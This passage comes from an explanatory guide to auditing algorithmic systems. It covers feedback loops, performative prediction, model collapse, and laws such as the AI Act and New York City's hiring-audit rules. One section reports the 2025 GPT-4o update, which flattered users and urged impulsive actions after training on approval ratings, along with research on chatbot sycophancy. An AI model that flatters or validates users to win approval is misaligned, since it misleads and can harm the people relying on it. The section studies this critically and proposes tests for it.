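An auditor can make the same correction with patrol logs, or with inspection logs if the system directs fraud investigators or safety inspectors. The correction doesn't help if officers search more aggressively in one district, because each patrol there will still find more. All the evidence also comes from simulations, which leave out the possibility that patrols deter crime. Deterrence would work against the loop by reducing discoveries where police go most often.

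### Predictions that change the outcome

Patrol data can mislead a model even if crime itself stays the same. In other cases, the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky. The higher payments make those borrowers more likely to default.

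Suppose the share of borrowers who default, *r*, depends on the predicted risk, *p*, like this:

*r* = 0.10 + 0.5*p*

The bank trains its first model on loans made before it charged for risk, when 10% of borrowers defaulted. The model predicts 0.10, the bank raises the interest rate accordingly, and defaults rise to 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The model now underestimates defaults, so the bank retrains it to predict 0.15, and defaults rise to 0.175. With further retraining, the predictions approach 0.20, where the prediction equals the default rate it produces, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

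Perdomo and colleagues call a model like the last one performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle on one model. If the 0.5 in the example were 1.2, each version would predict more defaults than the last until the bank expected everyone to default.

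The stable model would pass a calibration test, since it predicts that 20% of borrowers will default and 20% do. But half of those defaults happen only because of the predictions. The stable model also isn't the most accurate one available. Its average squared error is 0.16, whereas if the bank predicted zero risk for everyone and charged accordingly, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10.

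Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. They also point out that a company can reduce its model's errors either by learning to predict people better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An auditor who looks only at accuracy can't tell which the company did.

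To find out, the bank has to vary the interest rate independently of the borrower's actual risk. It could take 2,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 0.20, pick half at random and charge them the rate for a risk of 0.10. In the example, about 15% of that half would default, compared with 20% of the rest. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the interest rate affects defaults. Dividing the five-point difference in defaults by the ten-point difference in predicted risk gives the 0.5 in the formula.

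Performative effects can be beneficial. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of such effects, gives the example of predicting an illness to prevent it. As in the tutoring example, effective help makes a correct prediction look wrong, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might abandon a successful programme. The auditor should ask what effect the organisation wanted before deciding whether a change in outcomes is a fault.

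### Users who learn from the model

People may also repeat a model's errors in their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the amplification came from training on labels that were both slightly biased and inconsistent.

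Another 50 people then did the task. Working alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. Their initial answers became more biased over time, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, with an average of 56%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the model. The people who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time and did not significantly amplify the bias. Those who then saw these people's answers did not change significantly from their own baseline. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who disagreed with the model.

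The difference came partly from the model's answers and partly from people's beliefs about AI. The share of "more sad" answers reached 55% in the last block when the researchers told participants that the model's answers came from a person, and also when they presented other people's answers as an AI's.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, with help from an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by only about 2 points. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates, and people thought it had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were about equal. In a further experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After they viewed Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, the share who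 chose a white man rose from 32% to 38%. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

Glickman and Sharot describe the process as a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass through it and did not retrain the model on the answers of the people it had influenced. They also leave open how long the effect lasts, which matters for a recruiter who uses a tool only on some days.

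Glickman and Sharot replicated several of their own results, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, gives reasons to want independent replication. Of the hundreds of papers Collins read in the field, fewer than 10% had openly available data, and hardly any researchers had registered their plans in advance. The essay doesn't discuss Glickman and Sharot's work.

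Related experiments by other teams do support the basic finding. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a made-up medical task with help from a biased AI, and went on making its errors after the help stopped. The same researchers then tested whether warnings help, with a plan they had registered in advance (Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). In their first experiment, 175 students looked for a fictional disease in tissue samples. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, and the students were wrong about it this often:

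| What the researchers said about the AI | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

After the AI was gone, students with no information about accuracy made errors on only 3% of equally difficult samples of another type, so the 19% error rate suggests they had picked up its mistake. But errors fell once the help stopped, and the differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant. The warning clearly helped while people were using the AI, but the evidence that it prevents a lasting bias is weaker. In a later experiment, people who were warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

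The influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people across four experiments to choose personality traits that matched strangers' faces. People's choices became more stereotyped after they received advice that followed gender stereotypes. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, though people followed it less readily. The increase in stereotyping appeared again when the researchers repeated their initial experiment with larger groups.

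An auditor can test whether staff, such as recruiters, are picking up a model's mistakes by giving them a set of cases to judge without it, once before the model is introduced and again every few months. The set should include cases that the model gets wrong. If recruiters who use the model increasingly make the same mistakes it does, and colleagues who don't use it do not, the recruiters probably learned those mistakes from the model. This matters most if the company treats recruiters' overrides as an independent check or uses their decisions as new labels.

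### Clicks and recommendations

Many online systems learn from their users continuously. A recommender, which chooses the videos, songs or posts to show each person, usually learns from clicks or viewing time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that its predictions can be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to click on what the site displays prominently.

Suppose a site has two equally good videos. Each gets 10 clicks per 100 visitors at the top of the page and 4 per 100 further down. If the site shows 1,000 visitors video A at the top and video B further down, A gets 100 clicks and B gets 40. A model trained on these totals will keep A at the top. The auditor can detect the error by having the site swap the positions for a random sample of visitors, or by comparing each video's clicks with the average for its position.

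The evidence is mixed on whether this loop gradually narrows what people see, as critics often claim. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues studied users of the film site MovieLens and found that the recommendations became slightly narrower over time. Yet the range of films narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

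Holtz and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem with a randomised experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and others got podcasts popular with people of similar age and sex. Personalised recommendations increased listening by about 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users about 6% more diverse.

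Guess and colleagues randomly switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw more posts from sources with politically mixed audiences, which suggests that the usual algorithm had been showing them fewer of these posts. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change measurably in three months. Three months may be too short to detect a slow effect, and the users' friends were still using the ordinary feed.

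An auditor should define narrowing before measuring it. The definition should state whether narrowing concerns what the site shows or what people choose, one person's range or everyone's, and topics or political viewpoints.

### Approval and flattery

Chatbots that learn from approval ratings can have a different problem, because people may approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

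OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In part of the model's training, reward signals rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. That was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the users' ratings contributed.

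The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

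A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, found flattery common across leading models, so the problem was not confined to one update. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the study also showed that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. People may therefore give high ratings to answers that harm them, and a developer who trains on those ratings would make the model more flattering.

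To test for this, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. One option is to ask the model questions with known answers twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to that answer. If a new version raises approval from 80% to 84% but switches 45% of the time instead of 30%, the rise in approval is a reason for concern.

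### Models trained on model output

People publish text and images made by AI, and developers collect them from the web to train later models. This can damage models over several generations, an effect that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of content disappear first. If one document in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is in the dialect. A successor trained only on those documents could not recover it. In experiments with a small language model, Shumailov and colleagues found that performance got worse when each generation learned only from the previous one's output, but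 fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

Developers rarely throw away all their old data, so the first experiment is harsher than normal practice. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Others think this only delays the problem, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that developers may need fresh human data each time. According to *Position* (2025), a position paper, the number of generations before total collapse in the simplest mathematical model grows with the size of the dataset, so total collapse is virtually no threat at present. Rare material could still vanish much sooner, which matters more to an auditor concerned with minority groups.

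Bias can grow before a model obviously deteriorates. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies, then repeatedly trained it on biographies it had completed itself. They measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. After one round, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 on their scale, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved. After five rounds, the gap was 19.4 and the test score had fallen from 42% to 32%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable.

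With another way of generating the biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, so bias doesn't always grow with each round. Larger models may also behave differently. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that bias stays more stable when a model's outputs closely match the proportions in its training data and when developers add more human-labelled examples each time. An auditor should ask what share of each version's training data came from a model, and whether the developer still has the original human data. The auditor should also test each version on the same human-written examples, including enough from small groups to detect whether the model gets worse at handling them.

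### How to audit for a loop

The auditor needs a log of what the system showed people as well as what they did. For each output, the log should record the time, model version, score, position on the screen and whether the user saw the output before deciding. If users first write down their own answer, the log should include that too. Without these details, the auditor can't distinguish a click on a prominent item from a click on one the user had to search for.

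The best evidence comes from a randomised group that the model does not influence. Ensign and colleagues note that sending an officer to a random district each day would reveal the true crime rates. Sending every officer at random would leave the model unused, but an organisation can randomise a small share of its decisions.

Suppose a benefit agency uses a model to choose which claims to check for mistakes, and also checks 1,000 random claims a year in each of two equally large districts:

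| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A's share of all recorded mistakes | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| Random checks that find a mistake, district A | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Random checks that find a mistake, district B | 10% | 11% | 10% |

In the agency's records, district A appears to be getting worse. The random checks show no clear difference between the districts, so the growing gap probably comes from where the model sends inspectors. If the rate in district A's random checks had risen too, claimants there might have been making more mistakes. The margin of error on each rate is about two percentage points, so these checks could miss a small difference. The agency would need about 15,000 random checks in each district to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 11%.

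When users learn from the model, the organisation should randomise by user rather than by decision. If a recruiter sees scores for some applicants, those scores may also influence decisions about the others, so it is better to give scores to half of the recruiters and withhold them from the rest. The model can still affect the control group indirectly. For example, a recommender's control group may see lists of items that became popular partly because they were recommended to other people.

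A control group also has drawbacks. Random checks inconvenience honest claimants, and withholding a useful medical warning could injure a patient. The organisation can instead randomise only the cases near the cut-off, where it is least sure what to do, or introduce the system at different sites in a random order and compare them during the rollout. A staggered rollout can reveal only the effects that appear before the last site joins.

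The auditor should repeat the measurements after each retraining and at fixed intervals in between, because users can change while the model stays the same. Keeping old versions of the model lets the auditor tell which has changed. If the old and new versions give different results on the same cases, the model has changed. If one version gives different results on last year's applicants and this year's, the applicants or their records have changed. Steady results don't rule out a loop, because the bank's model in the earlier example would have predicted 20% every year.

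Before launch, the auditor cannot yet measure a feedback loop but can simulate one. The auditor creates an artificial population in which two groups behave identically, gives one group more past records, and runs the organisation's model-training program for 20 rounds. Each round's predictions determine which new records the program receives. If the gap between the groups persists or grows, the auditor can add a correction, such as weighting by the number of inspections, and run the simulation again.

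The result depends on how strongly the auditor assumes people will respond. The bank's predictions settle at 0.20 if the response is 0.5, but at 0.125 if it is 0.2. The auditor should try a range of assumed values, then replace them with measurements from the randomised group once the system is running.

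## Checking compliance with the law

An auditor who has examined a model's target, data, results and feedback already has most of the evidence for a legal check. Laws contain phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "job related", and the auditor still has to work out which records would show whether the organisation met these requirements.

For each duty, the auditor writes down who owes it, when it starts, which records would show compliance and what finding would suggest a breach. The start date needs care because legislators have postponed or replaced several AI laws since 2025. Suppose the company with the sales-job model recruits in Berlin, Chicago and New York in December 2026. EU data protection law already covers the Berlin records, but the EU's main rules on training data won't apply to hiring models for another year. Illinois bans discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, and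 New York City requires a published audit. The auditor can establish the facts relevant to each law, but only a regulator or court can rule that the company broke one.

### The AI Act's rules on training data

The EU's AI Act treats systems used for hiring, credit, education and law enforcement as high-risk, and Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop them. The provider must follow these rules. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The company is therefore the provider if it built its own hiring model, but if it bought the model, the vendor is usually the provider.

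The left-hand column below summarises the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, and the right-hand column suggests how to check it:

| What Article 10 covers | Check on the sales-job model |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure | Compare managers' ratings with other measures of good sales work |
| Where the data came from and why someone first collected them | Trace a sample of rows to their source and find the privacy notice staff received |
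| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Count the rows after each processing step and explain any losses |
| Possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs | Compare results by group, and check whether high scorers get extra training that raises their ratings |
| Gaps in the data | Ask how the builders dealt with rejected applicants, who have no ratings |
| Whether the data represent the people the system will serve | Compare past employees with current applicants |

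The row on assumptions gives auditors a legal reason to ask about construct validity, and the row on biases covers feedback loops. But Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds. It requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible", so one auditor might accept a 5% label error rate that another would reject. Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details, but they are late.

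That delay is the main reason the EU postponed the rules. They were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An auditor in 2028 will therefore need the version history to tell whether a model is covered. Retraining on new data might not count as a significant design change, but switching from managers' ratings to customer retention probably would.

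An organisation can still ask for an audit against Article 10 before then. Because the duty doesn't apply yet, the report should state whether the system would meet it, rather than whether the system complies.

For some systems, a regulator can obtain records that a private auditor could not. When one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office can order access to the system, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

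### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare results by ethnicity or disability, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. The EU's GDPR treats information about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation as a special category, which organisations generally may not use without a specific exception. Sex and age are outside that category, so an auditor can usually compare results by sex or age on an ordinary legal basis.

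The AI Act's exception for bias testing originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026, under that year's amendments, a wider exception has also covered organisations that use such systems and those that make or use other AI systems. They do not have to rely on it, so a company that would rather not know about a disparity can choose not to use the data.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use sensitive data to test for bias only if the testing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The law firm Cooley notes that legislators restored the "strict necessity" test after the European Commission had proposed a looser standard.

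An auditor can help the organisation document why it needs the data, for example because made-up applications can't show real applicants' selection rates. But anonymous totals may be enough if someone else has already counted applicants and interviews by ethnic group.

Read literally, the condition on other parties could stop a company from giving the records to outside auditors. A safer arrangement is for the auditor to write the analysis program, watch the company run it on its own computers and take away only the counts. The auditor should first test the program on invented records with a known gap, to make sure it reports the gap correctly. The auditor should also keep the program and the counts, because the company must eventually delete the sensitive data and it may then be impossible to repeat the original calculation.

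### Why the organisation collected the data

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the company's managers rated staff to decide pay and plan training, using the ratings to train a hiring model is a new purpose. Unless the staff consented or a law allows it, the company must judge whether the two purposes are compatible. The GDPR requires it to consider factors including the link between the purposes, its relationship with the staff, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards.

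The auditor can check the training data column by column. For each column, the auditor finds the privacy notice in force when the company collected the data, compares the stated purpose with the new one, and asks for the company's written assessment, which should date from before the company built the model. Reusing the ratings might be justifiable, since both uses concern performance at work and the model makes no decisions about existing staff. Reusing sick notes that employees submitted to claim sick pay would be much harder to justify.

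Compatible data may still be unsuitable, like the billing codes behind Epic's first sepsis model.

### Summaries of training content

The AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the official form as a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data, and what the developer did about copyright and illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

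In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the form into a checklist of 242 points. They scored each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the important ones more weight. In January 2026 they found only five documents to score, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it to meet the EU's requirement.

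The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI, an image-generation company, wrote that it trained its model only on licensed data. Its summary scored 95% for usefulness, but the scoring did not test whether that statement was true. An auditor with inside access could test it by tracing a sample of entries in both directions between the summary and the training logs.

More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count for August 2026 and describes the summaries as very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab, where two of the checklist's authors work, later raised its count to 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency*, though some of the increase may come from better searching. The lab also says the AI Office is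 investigating compliance.

California has required similar disclosures since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents in response, and describes OpenAI's as a short summary.

### Platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives each platform an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the platform must publish the report. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform must explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

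Some of the duties are easy to test. For example, each recommender system on these platforms must have an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can create accounts with very different viewing histories, turn on that option, and compare their feeds at the same time and place. If the accounts that watched football still get more football than the others, the option isn't working.

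Other duties leave much more to judgement. Platforms must assess the risks they create for fundamental rights, including discrimination, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce them. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree about what is reasonable. Readers of an audit report should therefore check what the auditor tested before relying on a positive opinion.

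### Disparate impact in the United States

American employment law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A case has three steps:

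1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

In the earlier example, the company interviewed 40% of men and 24% of women. With 500 applicants of each sex, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the auditor has evidence for the first step. The company might respond with a study showing that the model's scores predict sales performance. The auditor should check whether that study measured performance by managers' ratings, which may share the model's bias.

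At the third step, the auditor's retraining experiments serve as legal evidence. Suppose a version of the model trained on customer retention predicts performance just as well and selects the same number of people, but chooses 35% of men and 29% of women. The impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.83 with no apparent disadvantage to the company. The company can't get the same result by setting a lower cut-off for women, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores or cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. The auditor should instead look for alternatives in the target, the features and the training data.

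The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work, told staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 statute is still in force, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. But fewer of them will have a federal agency to investigate for them, which makes employers' records and private audits more important.

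### State laws and cases

States have taken different approaches. In Illinois, amendments to the Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and forbid discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). They also forbid using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. An auditor can begin to check for this by reading the system's list of inputs.

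Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a dispute. In California, an auditor should therefore be able to get several years of results that an employer elsewhere might have deleted. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated systems for significant decisions.

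Before Colorado's 2024 AI Act took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law. The Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to carry out yearly impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000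 per violation. An auditor checking compliance will mostly examine notices and records, so a company could pass the audit and still violate Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws.

Laws that don't mention AI can still apply to AI systems. In July 2025, Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that included unfair lending. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different results because their colleges had different default rates. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact. These allegations closely match the checks on features, labels and outcomes in earlier sections.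 No court ruled on the claims because the case settled, but Earnest also agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for hiring decisions made using its product. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they give vendors a reason to audit results across all their clients, and auditors a reason to record which settings each employer chose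 and which came from the vendor.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to make audits of hiring and promotion tools compulsory. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies when a tool's output replaces or "substantially assists" a human decision. Under the rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), that means the employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply.

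A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use it, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the company can choose and pay the auditor. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary with:

- the number of applicants in each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined
- each group's selection rate and impact ratio
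- the number of people whose group is unknown
- the date the employer began using the tool

It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore cost up to $44,000.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. In the city's worked example, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just under the four-fifths threshold. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

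When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the company interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, for an impact ratio of 0.33.

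### What the published audits contain

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants at first. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Since each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for audit reports until November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

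Their analysis shows how little a reader can learn from many of the reports:

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Some applicants' race or sex was missing | 83% of audits |
| No date for when the employer began using the tool | 86% of audits |
| No job or position identified | 62% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
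| Test data instead of records from real use | 16% of reports |

In several audits, race or sex was unknown for most applicants. Using the kind of bounds described earlier, the researchers calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

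The share of audits with a ratio below 0.8 is compatible with an earlier finding, although it sounds worse. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough for a report to count toward the share. Many of the low ratios may also come from small groups.

An employer can rely on an audit that pools records from several companies, as long as it contributes any records of its own. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. Gerchick and colleagues suspected that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rules permit this, but the pymetrics records showed that a tool can have no apparent adverse impact across many employers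 and still have one in a particular job.

Test data caused a more basic problem, because the rules allow it when there aren't enough real records but don't say where it should come from. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does.

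Some companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it declared a failure. Published results probably look better than the full set of audit results, because an employer that dislikes its results can stop using the tool or decide that the law does not apply to it.

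Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. They have published their data and code, though, so others can check the counts.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 in a December 2025 report. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

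The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The city has not fully investigated them, so they are unconfirmed. This breakdown comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells audits under the law. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published something, so the review does not measure how many employers ignored the law altogether.

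The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have little reason to complain if they don't know that software rejected them, and they are least likely to know when an employer has failed to give notice.

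The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate the 17. A separate law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

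### Why a legal pass does not show that a system is fair or valid

Local Law 144 doesn't require evidence that a tool measures anything, so a tool that picks applicants at random would do well under it. Its selection rates would be about equal for every group, and the employer could publish excellent impact ratios, even though strong applicants for a sales job would have no better chance than weak ones.

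Disparate-impact law requires evidence that a tool's scores are meaningful, but only after someone has shown a disparity. An employer whose tool selects men and women at equal rates may never have to provide it. The AI Act comes closer to a general requirement, since Article 10 will require providers to examine what their data are supposed to measure. But a provider could document its assumptions thoroughly and still be wrong about them.

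Legal tests also cover only the groups and practices that legislators chose. The audits New York City requires leave out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley sued Workday. A model could satisfy the city's rules while rejecting nearly every applicant over 50.

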